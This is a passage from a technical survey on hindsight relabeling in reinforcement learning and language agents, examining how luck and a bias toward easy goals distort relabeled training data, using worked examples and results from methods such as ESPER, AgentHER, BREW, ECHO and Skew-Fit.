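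These losses occur at 1% noise, so it is unclear whether "nearly deterministic" is a useful condition. More reassuringly, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that after any finite number of rounds, the success rate is near-optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic.

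The two results are consistent because Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples change other things besides the noise. In the first, the target return would never occur without noise. In the second, the old policy takes the good action less often as the noise decreases. If the old policy instead takes the good action a fixed 10% of the time, the imitator takes it 92% of the time at 1% noise and 99% at 0.1%.

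For an unlimited number of rounds, the 2025 paper proves near-optimality in two special cases and for a version that mixes random actions into the policy after every round. The general case is open. The paper also gives examples of stochastic environments where an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities changes the success rate considerably. These results apply to finite environments with unlimited data and an exact fit.

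Imitation remains less capable than Q-learning even without noise. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran experiments in deterministic environments, and methods based on Q-values did better on most of the datasets, especially in mazes that required combining parts of different trajectories. The Bellman update can join the beginning of one trajectory to the end of another where they meet, which an imitator that selects trajectories by their final outcome generally cannot do.

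### Labels that leave out luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proposed changing the label so that it depends only on what the agent did. They illustrate the need for this with a gambling task that closely resembles the risky-step example. The old policy picks among three actions at random. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5, and the remaining action is a gamble too. Among the trajectories that earned exactly 1, a third took the second action. An imitator asked for a return of 1 therefore earns

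$$\tfrac13\times(-2.5)+\tfrac23\times1=-0.17$$

on average, however much data it has. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists this failure among the method's limitations.

Paster and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 states which labels are safe. An agent can reliably achieve what a label $z$ asks for exactly when knowing the label reveals nothing about how the environment responded:

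$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z)=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

HER has no hindsight bias under essentially the same condition. In the gambling task, a return of 1 violates this condition because the gamble always pays off in trajectories with that label.

Their method, ESPER, looks for labels that satisfy the condition in three stages:

1. A neural network sorts the trajectories into clusters. A second network tries to predict each next state from the current state, the action and the cluster, and the first network learns to make the cluster useless for this prediction. At the same time, the cluster must help predict the agent's actions, since otherwise the network could put everything in one cluster.
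2. A model learns the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy learns to imitate the actions, with this average as the label instead of the trajectory's own return.

In the risky-step example, one cluster would contain all the attempts that took the risky step, including those that fell into the trap, and would average 0.5. The safe attempts would form another cluster and average 1. A policy conditioned on an average of 1 would then imitate only the safe attempts.

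The experiments compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns Q-values from stored data. The tasks included Connect Four against an opponent that fails to use the rightmost column 20% of the time, and a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. The table shows the best average return for each method over three random seeds. The maximum return is 1 in every task.

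| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is uncertain. The paper's results table lists 0.8, but according to its text, this kind of agent could not exceed 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games. If 0.8 is correct, ordinary return conditioning beat CQL in Connect Four, and the harm from luck was modest. The 2048 result is clearer. Using all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not help ordinary return conditioning.

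Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, start from the same idea but don't use an average return as the label. Two quite different behaviors can have the same average, and a policy conditioned on that number would mix them. Their label $z$ is a list of numbers that a network computes from the rest of the trajectory. Training requires that

$$\operatorname{MI}(r_t;z\mid \text{history},s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \operatorname{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid \text{history},s_t,a_t)=0.$$

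Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Given the history and the current action, the label may therefore contain no information about the next reward or state, but it may still contain information about the agent's later actions.

Each label $z$ is a list of numbers, so a user can't easily know which one to request. A separate model therefore learns the average return $V(z)$ for each label. Before acting, the agent samples many labels, picks the one with the highest $V(z)$ and follows the policy for that label. Yang and colleagues proved that this policy earns an average return of $V(z)$ if the constraints hold exactly, the data reflect the environment's true probabilities and the networks fit perfectly.

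They first tested the method on a version of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example in which return conditioning fails whatever return is requested. The good action is rewarded with probability $1-p$ and the bad one with probability $p$, but the old policy takes the good action with probability only $p$. With $p=0.1$, always taking the good action gives an average reward of 0.9, while imitating the successes gives 0.5. From 1,000 samples, the method came close to the best possible result for every $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5, while return conditioning still favored neither action.

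The researchers ran a multi-step test on FrozenLake, a grid where the agent can slip sideways. They collected 100 trajectories from a trained policy, replacing some of its actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, their method and the Decision Transformer did about equally well. At 50%, their method was ahead. At 70%, the Decision Transformer did little better than copying all the data without labels, while their method still learned reasonable policies. The imitation formula would predict this pattern. The imitator picks up the old policy's habits, so luck does less harm when those habits are good.

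Yang and colleagues also dispute Theorem 2.1. In their counterexample, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and a cluster contains the trajectories 00 and 11. A policy without memory learns to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability both times, so it also produces 01 and 10, which are not in the cluster. In the theorem as Paster and colleagues print it, the policy receives the full history, so it would remember its first choice. The counterexample therefore doesn't refute the printed theorem, but it does apply to the memoryless networks that Paster and colleagues found sufficient in practice.

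### From returns to goals

Both methods were designed for returns and do not transfer straightforwardly to relabeled goals. ESPER replaces a lucky return with an average, but "glass on the shelf" and "glass on the floor" have no average. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test goals for which a mean may be less appropriate, such as images. They also warn that ESPER needs a decent model of the environment and that its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

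Yang and colleagues' approach seems easier to adapt. A model could learn how often the behavior behind each label reaches each goal, instead of one average return per label. In the risky-step example, it would learn that one kind of behavior reaches G half the time and the other always does, so an agent asked for G would follow the second. But the model would have to estimate the chance of success, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary, and it would have to learn this from failures as well as successes.

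*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) addresses the failures more directly. It points out that GCSL uses a trajectory only as a positive example for the goal it reached, and ignores that the same actions failed to reach the original goal. Its method, GCSL-NF, adds this negative feedback to training. In the example, 25 of the 50 risky attempts aimed for G but ended in the trap, and these are the samples that ordinary imitation lacks.

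Whether negative feedback removes the error depends on how much each failure counts. Suppose, as a simple illustration rather than the method's actual rule, that each failure cancels one success. The risky step then scores 25 − 25 = 0 and the safe route scores 50, so the imitator never takes the risky step. But if the risky step worked 60% of the time, it would score 30 − 20 = 10, and the imitator would still take it in one attempt out of six.

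## How much does chance distort relabeled data from language agents?

Nobody seems to have measured hindsight bias in relabeled data from language agents, although a published study would be easy to miss in such a fast-growing literature. Most of these agents imitate relabeled trajectories, so an action that works half the time should still get half the weight of one that always works. The harm depends on how often chance decides a task's outcome and whether the relabeling pipeline's checks catch lucky successes.

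### Where chance enters a task

An agent that uses websites and online services depends on many things it doesn't control. A service may time out on one call and answer the next. A shop may sell its last item between two visits, and a search engine may rank pages differently an hour later. A user, real or simulated, may answer a question clearly or misunderstand it. The agent also sees only part of the situation. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated company in which an agent has to collect information from colleagues without knowing who has it. An agent that asks the right person first may have chosen well or may have been lucky.

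Ding counted the causes of agents' failures on two benchmarks. Tool errors made up 25.4% of failures on ToolBench, where agents call real web services, but 4.2% on WebArena, where they browse copies of websites. Ding attributes the difference to unreliable remote services. These figures measure chance only roughly, because a service that has shut down for good fails every time, and chance can also cause other kinds of failure.

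Some of this randomness is harmless. If a shop's website is down 10% of the time whatever the agent does, relabeling loses a tenth of the orders placed by each method, and their proportions stay the same. The language model's random sampling also doesn't cause hindsight bias, because the trajectory records the words it produced. Chance distorts the data when one method of doing the task depends more on luck than another.

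### A lucky order

Suppose an agent is asked to order a red kettle but picks a blue one by mistake. It can place the order through an express service, which works on 40% of calls, or through the ordinary checkout, which takes more steps but always works. If an express call fails, the agent gives up. In this invented example, the agent makes 100 such runs and uses each method in 50 of them.

| Method | Runs | Orders that went through | Success rate in the relabeled orders | True success rate |
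|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express service | 50 | 20 | 100% | 40% |
| Ordinary checkout | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The relabeler changes the instruction of the 70 completed orders to "Order the blue kettle". The 30 failed calls don't appear under that instruction. The relabeler may store them under an easier goal, such as finding the kettle's price, or the pipeline may drop them. The rule-based version of Ding's filter, for example, discards every run whose failure it classifies as a tool error. This is a sensible way to avoid useless examples, but it also removes the evidence that the express service is unreliable.

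A model that imitates the 70 orders uses the express service 29% of the time and completes 83% of its orders. The original agent completed 70%, but always using the ordinary checkout would complete 100%.

The harm would be smaller if the agent could call again. With up to three tries, the express service would work 78% of the time. But the lucky trajectories contain no failed call, so the model can't learn from them to try again.

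### What a judge can verify

Relabeling pipelines often use a second language model as a judge. In the kettle example, the judge reads the order confirmation and correctly accepts the new instruction. This verifies that the trajectory reached the goal, but not that the same actions usually would. A trajectory may contain hints that chance played a part, such as an error message before a successful retry, but a clean success contains almost none. One success shows, with 95% confidence, only that the action works more than 5% of the time.

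Ding's verifier has this limit by design, because it is prompted to check whether the recorded observations support every claim in the new instruction. The human raters who checked the results also saw one trajectory at a time, and judged whether it correctly and completely demonstrated the instruction. They accepted 97.1% of the sampled WebArena pairs, but an order that succeeded by luck would pass this test as easily as one that succeeds reliably.

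Proposition 3.1 of the same paper is nevertheless titled "Unbiasedness under a perfect judge". A perfect judge accepts a pair of goal and trajectory exactly when the trajectory is a valid demonstration of the goal. With such a judge, according to the proposition, every accepted pair is a correct sample from the support of an ideal goal-conditioned policy, which is the set of pairs that the policy produces with probability above zero.

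To give unbiased averages, a sample must normally also contain each kind of case as often as it should occur, at least after weighting. Suppose the ideal policy uses the express service for one order in a hundred. All 20 express orders are then in its support, but they make up 29% of the relabeled data instead of 1%.

If the ideal policy never uses the express service, the conclusion is wrong for these orders, because that policy would never produce them. The proof sketch relies on the goal coming from observations that actually occurred, which shows that the actions can lead to the goal, but not that an ideal policy would choose them. One repair would be to require that a valid demonstration use actions the ideal policy would take. A perfect judge would then have to know how reliable the express service is, which it can't learn from one trajectory.

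Ding calls the proposition a plausibility argument, not a guarantee for deployment. Its corollary for imperfect judges has the same gap. If $p$ is the share of accepted pairs that are valid, the expected gain from training is at least

$$p\,\Delta-(1-p)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain under a perfect judge and $\varepsilon$ is the most harm an invalid pair can do. With $p=0.971$, the bound is positive as long as $\varepsilon$ is no more than about 33 times $\Delta$. A lucky order has a true label, so it counts as valid and adds to the gain in this formula, even if training on it makes the model less reliable.

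### When the text alone decides the outcome

Chance can't distort some relabeled data from language models. Suppose a model has to combine 3, 7 and 25 to get 50, and it writes $25+7\times3$. The result is 46, so a relabeler can change the target to 46 and store the calculation as a correct solution. The calculation will give 46 every time.

In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Adding the same piece to the same text always produces the same new state, so the environment is deterministic even when the model samples its words randomly. The relabeled targets may still differ from the ones users care about, but luck doesn't make any step look more reliable than it is. Programs that run on fixed inputs are usually deterministic too.

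Good results on arithmetic are weak evidence that relabeling works in interactive tasks, where the text of the trajectory may not determine the outcome. When an agent orders a kettle, for example, the outcome also depends on how the service responds.

### Running the agent again

One way to avoid selecting lucky outcomes is to have the agent attempt the relabeled instruction as a new task. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that learns by writing notes instead of changing its weights. A language model summarizes a failed run and proposes a task that the agent's behavior would have solved. The agent then attempts that task once, a grader marks the attempt, and another model extracts lessons from it, whether it passed or failed.

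The rerun removes the selection because the goal is fixed before the new attempt begins. If the agent tried the express service again for the 20 lucky kettle orders, about 12 of the calls would fail, and the notes could include a warning against using the service.

About half of the originally failing runs passed after relabeling and rerunning. This is the closest of these results to a reliability estimate, but a rerun could have failed because the proposed task didn't match what the agent did, because the agent acted differently the second time, or because the environment responded differently. Kirtania and colleagues write that a rerun isn't guaranteed to reproduce the original trajectory, and they welcome this because it exposes the agent to related behaviors.

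The number is also uncertain. The paper reports that relabeling raised the share of passing runs from 50% to roughly 66%, but replacing half of the failures with successes would have given 75%, and adding all the reruns to the original data would have left the share at 50%. The samples were also small, with about ten reruns for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

With relabeling, success rose from 56.8% to 61.7% on OSWorld with one of the two models tested, from 59.1% to 62.5% on customer-service tasks, and from 46.8% to 48.5% on spreadsheet tasks. Kirtania and colleagues compared versions with and without the whole procedure, so these gains don't show how much the rerun contributed. The researchers also didn't vary how random the environment was.

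### Rewriting the actions as well

Hu and colleagues go beyond changing the goal with ECHO, a method that has a language model identify goals the agent could have achieved and write a short plan for each. In one grid-world example, an agent fails to pick up a grey key but passes a grey star. ECHO stores a plan for picking up the star, which the agent never tried to do.

The language model only predicts that ECHO's plan would succeed, whereas in ordinary relabeling the outcome actually happened once. This means the plan isn't selected for having been lucky, but if the kettle agent had only looked at the express service, ECHO could store a plan to order through it without any evidence that the service works.

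Hu and colleagues checked 40 plans from the grid world by giving them to the agent as instructions. The agent reached the goal with 34 (85%). In four of the failures it departed from the plan, and in the other two the plan contained an impossible step. With 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 93%. The result is good evidence that the model rarely invented impossible plans here, but the objects returned to the same places before each attempt, so a plan that was correct once would probably stay correct.

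ECHO replaces its stored plan for a goal when a new one is shorter, which could cause trouble in less predictable environments. In the kettle example, the express plan would replace the more reliable checkout plan. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an overly short plan could block better ones, but say this was very rare in their experience.

In the grid world, ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than an agent's without memory. In the simulated company, it used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than such an agent, but its accuracy was 4.6% below the best method's. The tests didn't compare environments with different amounts of randomness, so they don't show whether the preference for short plans hurts performance more as randomness increases.

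### Scoring a whole group

Xu and colleagues' robot method keeps some of the failures that ordinary relabeling loses, because it scores all eight attempts in a group against the instruction taken from one of them. If one attempt put the tape in the bowl and five others dropped it, the data for "put the tape in the bowl" include those five failures.

The attempt that supplied the instruction is still a success by selection. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of achieving the new goal and the labels are correct, the expected success rate in the group is roughly

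$$\frac{1+7p}{8}.$$

For a goal that the robot achieves a quarter of the time, this is 34%, compared with 100% if only relabeled successes were stored. Leaving the selected attempt out of the estimate would remove most of the remaining bias. Xu and colleagues use the group score because GRPO needs comparable rewards within a group, and they don't present it as a correction for luck.

On simulated manipulation tasks with changed instructions, the method needed about 6 training steps to match the level GRPO alone reached after about 30. The paper also tested a method that imitates each relabeled trajectory. On one set of tasks, this imitator reached 1.5% success by step 20, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for GRPO with relabeling. The imitator may have done poorly partly because it had no failures to learn from, but the methods differ in other ways too.

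Xu and colleagues varied the noise in the robot's own actions and found that a moderate amount worked best. They also changed the objects' starting positions. Neither change makes the same action in the same state lead to different outcomes, so these experiments don't measure sensitivity to a stochastic environment. The physical robot must have faced some real randomness, but its trials didn't vary the amount.

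*RELACE*, a method for deciding which actions deserve credit, uses the outcome in another way. *RELACE* (2026) adds the final observation to the prompt and measures how this changes the probability of the recorded action. If the policy's probabilities were exact, Bayes' rule would give the ratio

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{outcome})}{P(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{outcome}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{outcome}\mid s)}.$$

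For a completed kettle order, the ratio is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, for the express service and 1/0.7, or 1.43, for the checkout. A call to the express service would therefore lose credit even in a run where it happened to work. But a language model's response to a changed prompt doesn't have to follow Bayes' rule, so this protection against rewarding luck isn't guaranteed.

### The nearest measurement

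*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance outcomes affect the lessons that language models write for later use. The experiment held the quality of a decision fixed while changing its outcome, but it involved no relabeling or training.

Nakayashiki registered the analysis in advance and tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks, each offering two tools. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. A model read about one more run, with an assigned success or failure, and wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model then saw the record of past runs, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool.

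After the better tool failed by chance, models given a lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they were given an irrelevant note. The effect was larger when the record didn't say that failures were independent, but in that case a recent failure might reasonably suggest a current fault. Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect. The rate fell to 3.1% when the instruction for writing the lesson didn't presuppose success or failure and allowed the writer to recommend no change.

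The case closer to hindsight relabeling is one where the worse tool succeeds by luck. Here the lesson had almost no measured effect, since the outcome changed the choice by only 0.2 percentage points more with the lesson than with an irrelevant note. This is mildly reassuring about written lessons but is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because the models choosing a tool could see its record over at least 180 runs, whereas a model trained on the kettle orders would have only the successful examples.

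### Repeated reruns

The missing measurement is simple in principle. Researchers could have an agent attempt a relabeled task several times and count the successes, excluding the original one. Because the goal doesn't depend on the outcomes of these new attempts, their success rate is an unbiased estimate of reliability under the conditions of the reruns.

A rerun can either replay the stored actions or let the agent attempt the task again. Replaying measures how reliable those actions are, but it works only if the environment can return to the same starting point and the actions still make sense there. A new attempt measures how reliable the agent is, including any change in its behavior.

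A single rerun per task is enough to estimate the average success rate, but not to find the unreliable tasks. If half of all tasks pass, each task might pass half the time, or half of them might always pass and the rest never. A second rerun separates these cases, because a quarter of the tasks would pass both times in the first case and half would in the second.

Filtering individual examples takes more attempts. The table shows how often an action would pass every rerun.

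| True success rate | 1 rerun | 3 reruns | 5 reruns | 10 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 6% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Five replays would remove nearly all of the lucky express orders, but they would keep most actions that work 90% of the time. If every way of reaching a goal is unreliable, a strict filter may leave no examples for that goal, so comparing different ways of reaching the same goal is better than requiring a fixed success rate.

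Cost is the main obstacle to rerunning every accepted example. Ding relabeled 3,000 failed trajectories for $2.98, and fine-tuning brought the total to $7.18. According to the paper, 200 new WebArena attempts with GPT-4o would cost more than that total, which implies more than 3.5 cents per attempt. Rerunning each of the 2,144 accepted examples five times would therefore cost more than $380. Measuring the size of the problem would take only 200 randomly chosen examples, and rerunning those five times each would cost about $36 at the same minimum price.

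Reruns also take time. Kirtania and colleagues needed about 25 minutes to rerun ten computer tasks once, so five reruns of each would take about two hours without further parallel processing. Outside a test environment, some tasks can't be repeated safely. An agent can't place five real orders to check whether the first succeeded by chance, and a person who has already answered the agent's question may respond differently the second time.

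## Why do easy goals dominate relabeled data?

Relabeled goals come from what the current agent achieves, and an agent mostly achieves easy things. The goals can therefore be skewed even in a deterministic environment, where most of them may be ones that users rarely ask for. Rerunning a relabeled task can reveal that its success was lucky, but it doesn't change which tasks the data contain.

### Three tasks on one website

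Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at tasks on an account-management website, and a relabeler lists every goal each attempt achieved. The table gives invented results for three tasks and the success rates of a model trained on the labels.

| Task | Labels | Share of relabeled data | Share of users' requests | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the settings page | 900 | 80% | 20% | 95% |
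| Change the billing address | 200 | 17.8% | 40% | 60% |
| Cancel a subscription with a refund | 25 | 2.2% | 40% | 10% |

There are 1,125 labels because one attempt can achieve several goals. The model's average success rate depends on which mix of tasks it faces:

$$\text{relabeled mix: } 0.8\times0.95+0.178\times0.6+0.022\times0.1=0.87$$

$$\text{users' requests: } 0.2\times0.95+0.4\times0.6+0.4\times0.1=0.47$$

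A developer who tested the model on relabeled tasks would overestimate its usefulness by 40 percentage points, although every label is true. The test would also mislead the developer about what to improve. Raising the success rate for refunds from 10% to 60% would add 20 points on users' requests but only about 1 point on the relabeled mix. Raising the rate for the settings page from 95% to 100% would add 1 point on users' requests and 4 on the relabeled mix. If every example counts equally, training on the relabeled mix also favors the settings page over refunds.

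The 900 easy labels have some use, since opening the settings page is the first step toward a refund, and they don't replace any of the 25 refund examples. But a network with limited capacity and training time mostly fits the most frequent examples, and 25 refund examples may be too few to learn from even without the easy labels.

### What a weak policy achieves

The best-supported cause of the skew is that a weak policy reaches few hard goals. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goals in HER's training data as a mixture, which in simplified notation is

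$$p_{\text{train}}(g)=\alpha\,p_{\text{asked}}(g)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{achieved}}(g).$$

With four relabeled samples for each original one, $\alpha$ is 1/5, so four fifths of the goals depend on what the policy can already do. Ding's web-browsing data has a similar proportion, with 500 original successes and 2,144 relabeled failures, so 81% of it is relabeled. The other 19% doesn't represent users' requests either, because it contains only requests the agent fulfilled, which were probably easier than average.

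Chuck and colleagues plotted 3,000 goals from a simulated game in which the agent must knock a target object to a given place. Many of the relabeled goals were trivial, such as leaving the target where it started, and overall, they matched the requested goals poorly. Li and colleagues also note that easy instructions are overrepresented in relabeled language data.

In the account example, this cause explains most of the skew. Suppose the 225 attempts that changed an address or obtained a refund all went through the settings page, and none did both. The other 675 attempts that reached the page got no further. If the relabeler had labeled each attempt only with its furthest outcome, the settings page would still have received 675 of 900 labels, or 75%. Labeling the intermediate steps as well raises its share to 80%.

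### Easy goals on the way to hard ones

Intermediate steps matter more when tasks are long and the agent is good at them. Suppose a task has five stages and the agent stops at the first one it fails. The table shows how many of the resulting labels are for the full task.

| Chance of completing each stage | Furthest stage labeled | Every completed stage labeled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 3% |
| 80% | 41% | 12% |
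| 95% | 81% | 18% |

If the relabeler labeled every stage, only 20% of the labels would be for the full task, even if the agent never failed. This follows from arithmetic, but its practical effect depends on how many goals a pipeline takes from each attempt.

HER draws substitute goals uniformly from later states, so places where the agent spends a long time supply more goals than places it passes through quickly. Luu and Yoo (2021), in *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment*, argue that this wastes samples because goals are chosen without regard to how much the agent can learn from them. They favored goals with a large gap between the current Q-value and its Bellman target. On four simulated robot tasks, their method needed 2.9 times fewer samples than HER. This suggests that many of HER's goals add little, but the method also changes which attempts the agent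 learns from, and a goal with a large gap isn't necessarily hard.

### How labels and filters could add to the skew

When several instructions fit the same attempt, the most generic one is usually the easiest goal because more outcomes satisfy it. In experiments by Sumers and colleagues, the agent before relabeling succeeded 7.1% of the time when the instruction named one of ten objects, while an equally uninformed agent succeeded 46.0% of the time when the instruction asked only for "a food" or "a toy".

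It is less clear whether relabelers prefer the generic description. Sumers and colleagues found that labels produced without examples often contained none of the ten object names. In one case the model wrote "ping pong paddle" where the task's word was "racket", but that label isn't easier to satisfy. Asking what color the object was, instead of what it was, also changed the labels, so the level of detail depends partly on the prompt. A general drift toward easy descriptions is therefore still an inference.

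Ding prompts the relabeler to match the complexity of the original request. This could prevent needlessly vague labels, but it can't turn an attempt that only opened the settings page into an example of getting a refund.

The effect of confidence filters is also an inference. Ding's judge checks every claim in an instruction, so an instruction with more claims has more chances to be rejected. If the judge accepted each true claim with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would accept a true instruction with six claims 74% of the time. Retries could add to this effect, because Ding's relabeler gets up to three attempts, and a simple way to pass after a rejection is to write an instruction with fewer claims.

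In the account example, suppose the three instructions contain one, three and six claims. The filter would then lower the refund task's share of the data from 2.2% to 1.8%. This change is small compared with the effect of the weak policy, but the filter would remove about a quarter of the refund examples, of which there were only 25.

Overall acceptance rates don't show whether a filter makes the data easier. Ding's pipeline accepted 78.0% of web-browsing attempts with one judge and 71.5% with two, but the second judge may have rejected false labels, hard ones or both. Sumers and colleagues discarded the half of their labels in which the model was least confident. For labels produced with the help of examples, this raised the trained agent's success rate from 52.9% to 78.6%, so a filter can be well worth using even if it also makes the data somewhat easier.

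### Goals the agent meets by doing nothing

An extreme version of the problem occurs in robotic pushing tasks. An untrained arm usually misses the box, so the box ends the attempt where it started. HER then takes that position as the goal and records a success at every step. *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) calls such samples misleading because the arm did nothing to cause the outcome.

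These samples can quickly dominate the data. If the arm misses the box in 95% of attempts and HER adds four relabeled samples for each original one, at least 76% of all samples have a goal that the box already satisfies. Chuck and colleagues point out that the best behavior for such a goal is to leave the box alone, whereas almost every requested goal requires moving it.

Manela and Biess measured the effect in three simulated tasks where an agent had to pick up a ball and throw it at a target. They compared HER's substitute goals with a smoothed version of the actual targets, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Their filter drops a relabeled sample if its goal was already satisfied before the action.

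| Task | Divergence with HER | Divergence with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hand throws the ball | 2.03 | 0.34 |
| Hand throws the ball over a wall | 5.06 | 0.96 |
| Robot arm throws the ball | 2.32 | 0.86 |

HER almost never hit the target in these tasks, and the filter improved the success rate in all three. The agents trained without the filter also had inflated Q-values, predicting higher rewards than most of the more successful filtered agents did. Manela and Biess call this a bias in HER, but they don't attribute it to luck. The Q-values were probably inflated because the network learned from thousands of samples that doing nothing succeeds when the ball is already at its goal, and then generalized this to goals elsewhere.

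The filter doesn't remove goals that are easy to reach but not satisfied at the start. In the simulated air hockey used by Chuck and colleagues, gravity pulls the puck toward the agent's end of the table. All requested targets are in the other half, but when the agent misses the puck and it reaches the agent's end, relabeling counts the attempt as a success. The puck moves throughout, so checking whether it started at the goal wouldn't exclude these attempts.

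Their alternative relabels an attempt only if the agent influenced the target object. A learned model predicts how the puck would have moved without the paddle. If the actual movement was much less likely without the paddle, the paddle must have had an effect. Across simulated games and robot tasks, agents using this filter learned at least as fast as agents using the other methods tested, and up to four times faster. The filter removes goals that take no effort but keeps goals that the agent can reach by nudging the object slightly.

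### Retraining on achieved goals

Skew can grow if the agent's achieved goals also determine what it practices next. Suppose it starts with equal numbers of easy and hard goals. It always succeeds at easy goals, but when it tries a hard one, it succeeds half the time and otherwise achieves the easy goal. If each round's achieved goals become the next round's practice goals, the share of hard goals halves each round, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, unless the agent improves quickly enough to stop the decline.

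A similar loop occurs in *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024), a method for generating training examples for language agents. One prompt has a language model describe a trajectory as an instruction, and another has it carry out that instruction, which produces a new trajectory. After $k$ rounds, the distribution of trajectories $\tau$ is

$$p_k(\tau)=\sum_{\tau',g'}p_{k-1}(\tau')\;p_{\text{label}}(g'\mid\tau')\;p_{\text{agent}}(\tau\mid g').$$

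The last two factors favor behavior that the model can describe and carry out. Hard tasks could therefore disappear over several rounds, although this is an inference from the formula. The procedure limits this loss by ending the loop when a filter accepts an instruction and its trajectory, so a hard task can remain if the model describes it correctly the first time. Still, the loop raised the average score on ten difficult web tasks to 61.0, from 53.0 when each trajectory was labeled once.

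The most direct evidence of growing skew in language models comes from a study of math problems, *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024). In each of several rounds, the researchers had models attempt each problem several times, then fine-tuned them on the correct solutions. Most of these solutions were for easy problems, and the imbalance grew with each round until solutions to hard problems had almost disappeared.

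With only one or two tries per problem, three of the four models performed worse than when trained on the original human-written solutions. With more tries, most of the gain came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. Adding a reference solution for every problem a model had failed to solve improved the results. This supports the explanation that hard examples were missing, but the reference solutions also gave the models new information, so the better balance of easy and hard problems may not account for the whole gain.

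This experiment dropped failed solutions from the data instead of relabeling them. Hindsight relabeling would have turned each one into an example of some other, probably easier task. Relabeling could therefore shift the mix of tasks faster, though the mathematics results can't show this.

Retraining doesn't have to make an agent worse. Ding reports that *AgentHER* gained 10.4% over four rounds of redeployment. If users or designers keep supplying the original goals, as in standard HER, an agent that improves at hard tasks will also produce more hard examples. Repeated retraining is more dangerous when the agent sets its own goals from past experience.

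### Practicing rare outcomes

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, studied agents of this second kind. In one test, a simulated agent moved through four rooms and could reach nearly any goal it chose. When it drew its goals from past experience in proportion to how often it had visited each place, it mostly chose goals near its starting point, even though it could have reached more distant ones.

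They give rare states more weight when choosing practice goals. If $q(s)$ is the estimated frequency of state $s$ in past experience, the weight is $q(s)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is now a negative number that controls the strength of the correction. Suppose a robot has seen a door closed 90% of the time and open 10% of the time. With $\alpha=-0.5$, it would choose the open door 25% of the time, and with $\alpha=-1$, 50% of the time. Attempts to open the door then lead to new positions, which are also rare and receive more weight in the next round.

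In the four rooms, this soon spread the agent's goals almost evenly over the whole space. In simulated tasks with camera images, the goal distributions of earlier methods often collapsed. Without the weights, the sampled goals always had the door closed and often had the puck the robot was supposed to push at its starting position.

Pong and colleagues also trained a physical robot to open a door, once with the weights and once without. With the weights, the robot opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half. Without them, it only began to open the door after five hours. With only one run of each version, the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the simulation results.

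Pong and colleagues prove that the practice goals converge to an even spread over all possible states under certain assumptions, one of which is that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as the goals it tries. The earlier example with easy and hard goals violates this assumption because half of the hard attempts end at the easy goal. Reweighting would still help. If it restored an even split between easy and hard goals before each round, hard goals would stay at 25% of those achieved instead of continuing to fall, and their share would rise as the agent improved.

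An even spread can still differ from what users want. On the account website, each of the three tasks would get a third of the practice, but users ask for them 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. A real website also has many rare states that nobody wants to reach, such as obscure error pages, and an agent that seeks out everything unusual would practice reaching those too.

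## How far is relabeled agent data from what users ask for?

Some papers compare generated goals with benchmark tasks, and others describe what people ask agents to do, but few do both. The paper on AgentHER, Ding's pipeline for relabeling failed web-browsing and tool-use runs, analyzes the relabeled goals as well as the results.

### AgentHER's pipeline and results

The pipeline has four stages:

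1. A failure detector assigns each failed run one of six failure types, such as an incomplete task, a violated constraint or a tool error. It also decides whether the run contains anything worth relabeling and gives it a weight between 0 and 1. Runs with serious errors, such as invented observations, get a weight below 0.3, and the pipeline drops them.
2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent found or did, using only facts from the recorded observations.
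3. A relabeler, GPT-4o mini, writes a new instruction that the run satisfies. A model from a different developer, Qwen2.5-72B, then checks every claim in the instruction against the run.
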